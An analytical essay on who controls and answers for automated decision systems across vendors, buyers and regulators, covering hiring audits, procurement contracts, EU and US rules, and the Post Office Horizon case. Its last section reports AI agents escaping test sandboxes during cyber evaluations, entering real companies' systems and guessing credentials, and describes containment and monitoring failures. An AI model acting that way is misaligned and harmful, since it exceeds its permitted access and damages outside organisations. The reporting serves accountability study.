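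Suppose one firm's program reads résumés and records every date, including the year of graduation. It is as accurate for applicants of 55 as for those of 30. A second firm tests its ranking model on records without graduation years and finds no difference by age. An employer connects the two, so the ranking model now receives graduation years. The model learns from the employer's mostly young staff to mark down people who graduated in 1995. Both suppliers tested their products honestly, and neither test could have revealed the problem. Any of the three firms could fix the problem by removing the graduation year.

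Sharma and Molamohammadi describe two more obstacles to auditing. Suppliers update their programs and employers change their thresholds during the year, so an audit may describe a system that no longer exists. Job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed can also hold applicant data that an auditor needs without having a duty to share it. The paper contains no experiment and does not measure how often interactions cause bias, so it shows only that the problem is possible.

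They conclude that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. No firm could do it alone, but the firms could do it together. The employer could run the invented-résumé test described earlier on the finished system, then repeat it, changing one component at a time. In the example, the gap between older and younger applicants would disappear when the employer left out the graduation year. The employer would need the suppliers' permission and some of their engineers' time, which it is unlikely to get unless its contracts require them.

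Mobley and the other plaintiffs could proceed without seeing inside the software or identifying the faulty component, because Lin accepted the use of Workday's screening tools as a specific practice. Lin found that the complaint plausibly alleged a discriminatory element common to the tools across employers. At trial, Workday will probably point to its customers' settings, the data they supplied and the other vendors' products that its platform connects to. At one hearing it said that the Assessment Connector, a tool named in the complaint, was only a bridge to other companies' AI, but it offered no evidence for this.

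## Assigning control by contract, procurement rule and statute

The firms behind a decision system can agree in advance who holds each power over it, but they cannot foresee every situation. When the county signed its contract for the benefits system, neither side considered that an employer might redesign its payslips.

Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), developed a theory in which the owner of an asset holds the "residual control rights", meaning the right to decide everything about its use that the contract leaves open. If the county's contract does not mention retraining the scoring model, the integrator decides when to retrain it, because the integrator owns the model.

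Ownership also affects who will pay to improve the system. Suppose the county could spend $40,000 on correcting its past cases, and a model trained on them would then save it $60,000. If the integrator owns the model, the county cannot get the saving without the integrator, which can ask for a higher fee at renewal. If they split the saving equally, the county gets $30,000, which is less than it would spend, so it does not correct the cases.

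Now suppose the county owns the model and could run it with another firm, which would save it $50,000. It will not accept less than that from the integrator, and the two split only the remaining $10,000:

county's share = outside value + ½ × (total saving − outside value) = 50,000 + ½ × 10,000 = $55,000

The work is now worth doing, but the integrator has less reason to improve a model it does not own. The theory therefore favours giving ownership to the party whose investment matters more.

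The theory is less decisive for decision systems, for two reasons. First, two parties can each hold a copy of the same software, so the county could buy a copy and the right to modify it while the integrator went on selling the product to others. Second, the theory assumes that those who care about the outcome can bargain over it, but benefit claimants cannot. The county and the integrator might reach an agreement that suits them both but leaves thousands of people waiting for their money.

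### A clause for each power

The county can reduce its dependence on residual rights by writing down who holds each component of control.

| Component | Clause that the county could ask for |
|---|---|
| Seeing what the system does | The integrator records each score with its inputs, the model version and the threshold, keeps the records for three years, and supplies them within five working days |
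| Setting aims and thresholds | Only a named county officer may change the threshold or any rule that decides which applications the system holds |
| Changing the system | The integrator gives 30 days' notice of any change that could alter a score, including changes to data and settings, and the county may test the change and refuse it |
| Stopping it | The county may suspend automatic holds at any time without a penalty, and on exit it receives its records and rules in a form that another firm can use |
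| Correcting a single decision | The integrator corrects a wrong input within two working days, tells the supplier it came from, and lists everyone else affected within ten |

The integrator can keep these promises only if its own suppliers make similar promises to it. It cannot give 30 days' notice of a change to the language model if the model vendor gives it none. The county should therefore ask to see the matching clauses in the integrator's contracts with the cloud host and the data broker. It should also ask what happens if the integrator misses a deadline, for example, whether the county may withhold part of the fee.

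The right to refuse updates is the most expensive clause for an integrator to accept. If an integrator has 50 customers and each can stay on an old version, its engineers may have to maintain many versions at once. As a compromise, the county could refuse any change for six months, except urgent security repairs.

Vendors often give cities little control over the AI systems they buy. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed city employees who buy or oversee these systems. Some vendors refused to give cities data about their own staff or residents, or to let them opt out of new AI features. Others would not let a city keep its data out of model training. Many would not break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, often because they considered that information their intellectual property. One city that was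 struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Other vendors were open about their products' limits. A drone company told one city where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep them out of those places.

### What a liability cap does to the clauses

A liability cap like the one in Delta's contract with CrowdStrike can reduce the value of these clauses. Vendors often set the cap at roughly one or two years' fees.

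Suppose the county pays the integrator $200,000 a year and the contract caps the integrator's liability at the same amount. Each year the system has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the county $2 million in staff time and legal claims, and the integrator could prevent it by spending $30,000 on tests. Without the cap, the integrator's expected liability is $100,000 a year, so the tests are worth buying. The cap reduces that to $10,000, which is less than the tests cost. The cap would have to be at least $600,000 (30,000 ÷ 0.05) for the tests to be worth buying.

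A higher liability cap does not help if the integrator could not pay, so the county should also ask what the integrator's insurance covers. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that he negotiates over whether the vendor will pay if someone sues the city for bias. The city should check whether the cap applies to any promise to pay, because a capped promise may be worth very little.

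### How US cities buy AI

Cities can use such clauses only in purchases they negotiate. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and compared their answers with the cities' handbooks, policies and contract templates. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

In a full procurement, the city publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the bids, and lawyers negotiate the contract. But employees described several ways to acquire a system without these steps:

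- Staff can buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card if the price is below a set amount.
- They can sign up for free services or accept donated software.
- They can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without adding terms of their own.

When a purchase falls below the price limit for formal procurement, the city typically accepts the vendor's standard terms. In one city, the IT department often learned about such purchases only afterwards. The limits are based on the idea that expensive purchases carry more risk, which works tolerably for furniture but badly for software, because a free tool can process confidential records. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

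A vendor can also add AI to a product that a city already uses under a contract signed years earlier. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others could not switch off AI features in office software that their staff needed every day.

Three of the cities had changed their procurement practices for AI. Some added questions and contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Its standard vendor agreement requires vendors to have a plan for handling incidents, make repairs after an incident, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most cities adopted only some of these terms. Three cities also set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools that never reach the procurement department.

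The reviewers' power to reject a purchase made a large difference. Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, worked in a city where every AI purchase needed the reviewers' approval. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even when the vendor failed to meet the city's standards.

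The cities were also in a weaker position because they usually had to sign before they could use the product. Once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Some employees welcomed the chance to evaluate products themselves, but seven thought the vendor should do the monitoring and audits. A vendor has little reason to report unfavourable results, so a city that leaves all the testing to its vendor may never see them.

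Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. That fits what the employees they interviewed described, but 19 interviews cannot establish how often it happens. They recruited participants through personal contacts, and their sample leaned towards large cities. Small towns probably have even less bargaining power, since employees in the smaller cities felt less prepared.

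### New York City's hiring-audit law

A statute can impose duties that a buyer could not negotiate. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix or stop using a tool with a low ratio.

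For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched 391 employers' websites for the audits and applicant notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things, so two employers with the same tool can have different duties. The researchers use "null compliance" to mean that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

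Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a disparity could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The law puts its duties on employers, although most rent their tools from vendors that train and maintain the models. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software firms based elsewhere. Neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that vague definitions let auditors, vendors and employers settle what the law means in practice.

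Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Three weaknesses limit what these audits reveal about any one employer:

- An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often cannot tell. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses of one vendor's tools.
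- If there is too little real data, an auditor may use invented test data. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.
- For tools that give scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever threshold the employer applies. In the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women, about half of all applicants scored above 60, so the ratio at the median would be close to 1. An employer with a threshold of 80 would still accept women at half the men's rate.

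Missing information adds to the uncertainty, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of the men, 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, and an unknown number of 50 others whose sex nobody recorded. Suppose also that all 50 were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, and its ratio to the men's rate would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

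The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When they phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department also had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

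The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could help, although *Null Compliance* notes that the law gives the department no powers to investigate proactively. The city has a similar problem in its own offices. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

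Local Law 144 gives the public a limited view of some tools and does not assign control of the other components. It does not require anyone to change a tool after a bad audit, stop using it or reconsider a rejected applicant. An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. Illinois went further in January 2026 by prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and adding a duty to notify people, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

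### Records that several firms share

A yearly audit cannot show which version of a tool rejected a particular person. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological record of technical changes and who approved them. Later readers could check it for tampering. The record would start when a firm chooses a model, and would include the exact version, where the firm got it, the licence, and the uses the firm intended or ruled out. It would then list each change to prompts, training data, safety rules and tools, along with the tests that approvers relied on before each release. If a manager waived a test, the record would show who did so and why.

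Each firm would keep its own record, using the same identifiers and types of entry as the others, so that an investigator could connect the records. In the county's case, the integrator's entry for a held application would give the version of the language model, and the model vendor's record would show what had changed in that version. This could work even if some suppliers refused to take part, though their steps would be missing.

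Ojewale and colleagues also showed that such records are technically possible by writing software that creates them, but competing firms might not share them. A contract could require firms to share the records, but this might reveal trade secrets, and a firm that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write down as little as possible.

A more ambitious proposal, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is for governments to run a register that links every AI system to one or more named people or companies who answer for it. Software would check each system's actions against its contracts and the law while it ran, and cancelling a system's authority would stop it. The scheme would mainly assign the power to stop a system. The paper lists testing the design in practice among its open questions and acknowledges that participants who stay outside the scheme pose a difficulty.

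Brown draws a warning from the electronics industry. Companies there had codes of conduct and audits for their suppliers, yet a Brazilian police investigation in 2021 found that illegally mined gold may have ended up in phones and tablets. Every firm in a supply chain can have its paperwork in order even if nobody checks where the materials come from.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

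The EU's AI Act assigns duties to each firm in the supply chain according to its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a county in an EU country used the benefits system described earlier, the integrator would be the provider of the system, the county would be the deployer, and the model vendor would be the provider of a general-purpose model. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, find these terms unhelpful because they don't distinguish the firms in the middle that adapt a model for a particular use.

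The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that rank job applicants, assess eligibility for public benefits or score creditworthiness. The list does not explicitly mention tenant screening. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. A county that signs a three-year contract in 2027 should include these duties in it, since they will begin before the contract ends.

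Once the duties apply, the provider must design the system so that it logs events automatically and people can oversee it, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. The deployer must follow the instructions, give trained staff the authority to overrule the system, and check any input data it controls. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for someone who wants to challenge a decision, given that Carmen Arroyo waited eight months to learn why a landlord had refused her son.

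A firm that changes someone else's system can become its provider in three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects whether the system meets the rules or alters its purpose.
- It changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that the system becomes high-risk.

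The county could raise its threshold from 70 to 80 and remain a deployer, because the integrator designed the threshold to be adjusted in this way. If the county retrained the scoring model without the integrator, it would probably become the provider.

Under the third route, an employer whose recruiters start using a general chatbot to rank applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's vendor would normally have to give the employer information and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer that ignored such a ban would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. This discourages reckless use, but it does not give anyone control over a chatbot that recruiters are already using.

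Ordinary fine-tuning will rarely make a firm the provider of the underlying model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm becomes the provider when its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand payslips would take a tiny fraction of that.

The Act also requires some of the contracts that buyers struggle to get. The provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether a data broker's records would count as a component. Since August 2025, vendors of general-purpose models have also had to give firms that build on them documents about each model's abilities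 and limits, although many open-source models are exempt.

These rules help most with seeing what a system does and stopping it. The provider must correct a system that breaks the rules, but the deployer gets no right to refuse an update, and the model vendor may still withdraw a model. The Act does not settle who chooses the threshold. A person affected by a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the decision, but the Act sets no deadline for correcting a wrong decision.

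### Control in the EU's Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes control over a product a ground for liability. It covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim for defects without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it had released the product. The new directive limits this defence if the cause was still within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or an update, agrees to someone else doing so, or is able to supply updates, even if it does not. A firm that could have fixed a security flaw but did not may therefore be liable for any resulting injuries.

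Suppose a company sells an app that calculates insulin doses using another firm's model. Two years later the company approves an update to the model. The updated model recommends doses that are too high, and a patient is injured. The patient can claim from the app's maker, whose product is defective, and from the model's maker, whose component caused the defect. Neither can rely on a liability cap against her. The two firms can divide the compensation between themselves afterwards, and their contract matters at that point.

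Blycha and colleagues note that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A firm cannot avoid responsibility simply because the model has changed itself since the sale.

This definition of control is much closer to what firms can actually do than a contract clause that forbids updates. But it covers only the power to change a product, not the other four components. The directive applies to death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A person rejected because of a biased score, or one who loses a month's benefits, could not claim for that alone. Businesses cannot claim either, so the directive would not have helped an airline in Delta's position.

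### US federal procurement guidance

The US government has tried to use its position as a buyer of AI. In a 2023 statement cited by Johnson and colleagues, Senator Gary Peters said that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. These replaced guidance from the Biden administration.

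The purchasing memorandum covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies should negotiate terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier, monitor performance during the contract, and receive notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The notice term addresses the problem that cities had with software they already owned, but the memorandum exempts AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

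The memorandum on use adds duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, maintain human oversight and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

Together the memoranda address four of the five components, at least in part. They cover seeing, stopping and correcting through the agency's own duties, and changes through notice from the vendor. Notice does not let the agency hold back an update, and the memoranda do not require its staff to choose the threshold. For military systems, the Pentagon went further by demanding an "any lawful use" term, which sought to leave the choice of aims entirely to the buyer.

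The guidance binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to the city departments that Johnson and colleagues studied, or to a state that buys its own Medicaid software. It is also easier to undo than a statute. An agency that wants the guidance's protections to survive the next administration has to write them into the contract, and can enforce them only until the contract ends.

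## Establishing who had control after a failure

Contracts and laws assign powers in advance. After a failure, a reviewer has to find out who held those powers in practice, and the firms involved usually have an interest in the answer. The reviewer can use the same five components of control, but has to apply them to a time when people knew less than they do now.

The look-back has four steps:

1. State the outcome and fix the timeline. Record when the fault began, when it first harmed someone, when each party first had information about it, and when it ended. Logs and emails from the time are better evidence than later statements.
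2. For each party, record what it could see and do on each date. A firm that never opened its error log could still have seen what was in it.
3. Ask what would have happened if the party had acted, and mark each answer as nearly certain, probable or only possible. Then ask the same question about several parties acting together.
4. Decide, for each outcome separately, whether one party had control, several had it jointly, or nobody did.

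Who had control can depend on the date. Suppose the software in the county's benefits system starts to misread payslips on 1 March, and the integrator deletes extracted incomes after 30 days. In mid-March, the caseworkers and the integrator could have compared their information and seen that incomes had jumped. By mid-April, the integrator has deleted the figures from before the jump, and they might find nothing.

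### When two lapses were each enough

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" what a party did. This works badly when two mistakes were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose an applicant's correct risk score is 55, and the county's threshold for a hold is 70. An outdated job in the data broker's records adds 20 points, and a misread payslip adds another 20, so she scores 95. With only one of these mistakes she would still have scored 75, so under the but-for test neither mistake caused the hold.

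The NESS test avoids this result by counting a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The legal scholar Richard Wright named the test in 1985, and Braham and van Hees's causal criterion is a version of it. Here, the correct score of 55, the outdated job and the threshold of 70 are enough for a hold. Without the outdated job, the score in that set would be only 55, so the job is a cause. The payslip is a cause for the same reason. If the outdated job had added only 5 points, it would not be a cause, because no sufficient set would need it.

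The same problem can arise when parties fail to act. Suppose a repair requires a caseworker to report a fault and the integrator to correct it, and neither does. Each can truthfully say that acting alone would have changed nothing. The NESS test counts both omissions as causes, because either was enough to leave the fault in place. But where either of two checks would have caught the fault, the but-for test works, since each party could have prevented the harm alone.

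The NESS test identifies many causes. In the example, the county's threshold is also a necessary element, though there may be nothing wrong with it. To work out who had control, the reviewer still needs the record of what each party could see and do.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

The UK's Post Office runs many of its branches through subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed. In 2000 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If there was less in the till, the Post Office generally treated the shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt, and sometimes as evidence of theft or false accounting. The Post Office used Horizon's figures to make decisions about people, although the software made no predictions.

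Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, found that software errors produced "illusory" gains and losses, so many of the shortfalls did not exist. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives figures from his July 2025 report for the people blamed. The authorities prosecuted about 1,000 people, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. Some 236 went to prison, and thousands more wrongly lost their contracts or were suspended.

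The cases against subpostmasters depended on the claim that nobody else could have changed a branch's accounts. In August 2015, after a BBC programme raised the possibility of remote changes, the Post Office said nobody could edit the transactions that branches had recorded. It abandoned this position during a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. In the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. For years, Fujitsu's logs had recorded when its most privileged users signed in but not what they changed.

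This doesn't show that remote changes caused the shortfalls. Software errors probably caused far more of them, and the two sides had settled, so the court did not decide what had gone wrong in each branch. But because remote access was possible, a wrong balance alone did not show that the subpostmaster was responsible. Defendants could also check little for themselves. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

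| Party | What it could see | What it could do | If it had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Faults in the software and data from every branch | Repair faults, change branch data, tell the Post Office and the courts | Fewer false shortfalls, and probably fewer convictions |
| Post Office | Shortfalls and disputes in every branch | Press Fujitsu to investigate, stop demanding money, stop its own prosecutions | Almost certainly far fewer prosecutions |
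| Subpostmaster | The figures for one branch | Call the helpline, dispute the shortfall or pay it | Usually very little |

Williams was satisfied that some employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the online version of Horizon, introduced in 2010, showed false gains and losses. Jones (2025), in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, quotes him as writing that a number of Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version could make errors. Thompson's point about ignorance would lead to the same conclusion even for those who did not know.

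In the car park example, one office knew about the misread plates and another had the power to repair the cameras. The Post Office had both the knowledge and the power to stop the accusations, so it controlled whether to accuse people. Fujitsu had a hidden power over the records behind the accusations, but it may not have had sole control over them, because the Post Office, as its customer, could probably have demanded investigations and repairs.

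For a subpostmaster to learn that a fault might explain her shortfall, Fujitsu had to disclose the fault and the Post Office had to pass the information on. Each company could argue that the other's silence would have kept her from finding out anyway. Under the NESS test, both silences count as causes of her ignorance because either was enough to produce it.

### The moral crumple zone

The subpostmasters were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since they took the blame for a system they could not control. Her examples are mostly people who operate or supervise automated machines, such as pilots. The subpostmasters operated Horizon's tills, but their contracts also made them responsible for losses, so they faced demands for money as well as blame. Blaming them also protected Horizon from scrutiny, because each conviction seemed to confirm that its figures were right and made the next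 subpostmaster's denial harder to believe.

A reviewer can look for a crumple zone by comparing who bore the consequences of the failure with who held the five components of control. Subpostmasters, for example, had almost none of these components of control over Horizon. Another sign is that the blamed person can see only one case while someone else can see them all. The Post Office could have compared the number of unexplained shortfalls before and after it introduced Horizon, but a subpostmaster who saw only her own till might well have wondered if she had made a mistake.

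Records alone may not show who knew what. A passage from the litigation, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), describes how some Post Office staff tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu for the shortfalls at Mrs Stubbs's branch. None of them appeared as witnesses, so the judge could not say how much they knew or whether they had heard of similar cases. A reviewer should list the people who handled a complaint at the time and note which of them nobody has questioned.

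In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, says that "lots of people made choices over two decades". That is true, but it leaves out who made which choices. Thompson found the same fault with "information was not shared". Williams' first volume for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concentrates on the harm and on compensation. He has left some questions about the system itself to a later volume, and in July 2026 the inquiry still presented the first volume as its latest.

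Fujitsu has apologised for its role. In January 2024 its European head told Parliament that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute to the cost. By May 2026 it had paid nothing, while taxpayers had paid subpostmasters more than £1.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*.

### AI tests that reached outside companies

AI companies hire outside firms to test whether new models could help someone attack computer systems. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, builds simulated company networks for these tests. In 2026 it emerged that AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and entered the systems of real companies.

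The timeline below comes mainly from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of an Anthropic model enters outside systems, and nobody notices until August |
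| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| May | Google's model enters three companies' systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its test records and stops all its cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the AI companies concerned |
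| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident, which its first review had missed |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |

The timeline of a failure should stay open to revision. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and dated the earliest incident to April. The company later found a set of runs it had left out, which moved the start of the problem back about three months, to January.

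Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic wrote instructions telling its model that it had no internet access. The connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a "misunderstanding" with its testing partner. Meta attributed its own incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, seems to accept much of this, saying that the isolation controls had not been configured and that his company corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

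The failure may have involved a misunderstanding between firms as well as one firm's misconfiguration. An unnamed source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some support to this. The company explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to agree each test's setup and assumptions with customers in writing. So Irregular may have set the controls wrongly, and the AI companies may also have failed to ask how it had set them.

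The two companies also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic counts three incidents in three scenarios. A reviewer who accepted Irregular's version might check only that one scenario.

Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could each have reviewed the test records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular replies, in effect, that the problem was hard to spot. Records of simulated attacks are full of suspicious activity, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

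Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. Staff who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But someone could have checked whether the supposedly sealed environment was open by trying to reach an ordinary website from inside it before the tests began. Experts quoted in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* also thought monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the test.

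Anthropic halted its tests within a day of starting its review, and Irregular disabled the affected test. Presumably both could have acted months earlier if they had known. The companies on the receiving end of the tests had much less chance to stop them. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

### What would have happened if each had acted

If Irregular had blocked internet access, these incidents would almost certainly not have happened. If Anthropic had tested the connection first, it would probably have found the problem. Either step would have been enough, so both lapses pass the but-for test and the NESS test is unnecessary. Anthropic also suggests that accurate instructions about internet access might have changed how its models behaved.

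Anthropic had powers that Irregular did not. It ran the models without the safeguards it adds for ordinary customers, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to measure what the models could do, but it made the company more dependent on Irregular's environment being sealed. Anthropic also trained the models. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it called them a failure of operational security plus two problems with the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Only Anthropic could correct those two problems, so under the revised account it had a larger share of the control.

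Meta's public statement is about Irregular's part. Two days later, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question its containment, its real-time detection and its procedure for authorising reduced safeguards. Those questions correspond to seeing, stopping and changing the system. Meta was still investigating when it made its statement, so it would be unfair to treat that as its full account.

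Reports differ on how Google learned of the May incidents. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google "detected" them in July, while The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that someone disclosed them to Google at the end of July. If Google found them itself, its monitoring worked, although two months late, but if it learned of them from Irregular, it may have had no effective monitoring of these tests. Google thought the incidents did not require public disclosure.

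By the standard used earlier, nobody had control over whether these models stayed inside their test environments, although Irregular and its customers had the power to keep them there. Irregular had the network settings and Anthropic had the instructions. Comparing the two would have revealed the fault, but it seems that nobody did. Either company could have checked, and each may have relied on the other to do it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened environments without internet access and to monitor tests continuously. It would also help to name one person who confirms, before each test, that the environment is closed.

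### Telling hidden control from a gap

After a failure, firms can benefit from a wrong account of who had control. A firm whose control was hidden may prefer to spread the blame across many parties, which would have suited the Post Office and Fujitsu. If a firm instead left part of the system unchecked, it may prefer to blame a single party. For example, Meta would have less reason to build its own checks if its customers and regulators accepted Irregular's mistake as the whole explanation.

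The most useful evidence is often what a party did once it knew of the problem. Anthropic says it stopped its tests on the day it saw signs of a problem, which suggests that it had not acted earlier because it did not know. The Post Office kept treating Horizon's figures as accurate after some of its staff knew they could be wrong, so ignorance cannot explain its conduct as an organisation. The evidence is less clear for Google, which learned of its incidents in July but confirmed them publicly only in September. By then the fault was gone, and Google says it had contacted the affected companies.

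The reviewer also needs evidence beyond what the parties choose to release. The Post Office's denials about remote access were shown to be false only when a court could compel documents and question Fujitsu's staff. Most public information about the AI tests comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI still work with Irregular. Anthropic has hired METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to records from outside the period of the known incidents. That should let it check whether Anthropic's timeline is complete, though it cannot compel evidence from Irregular or the other AI companies.
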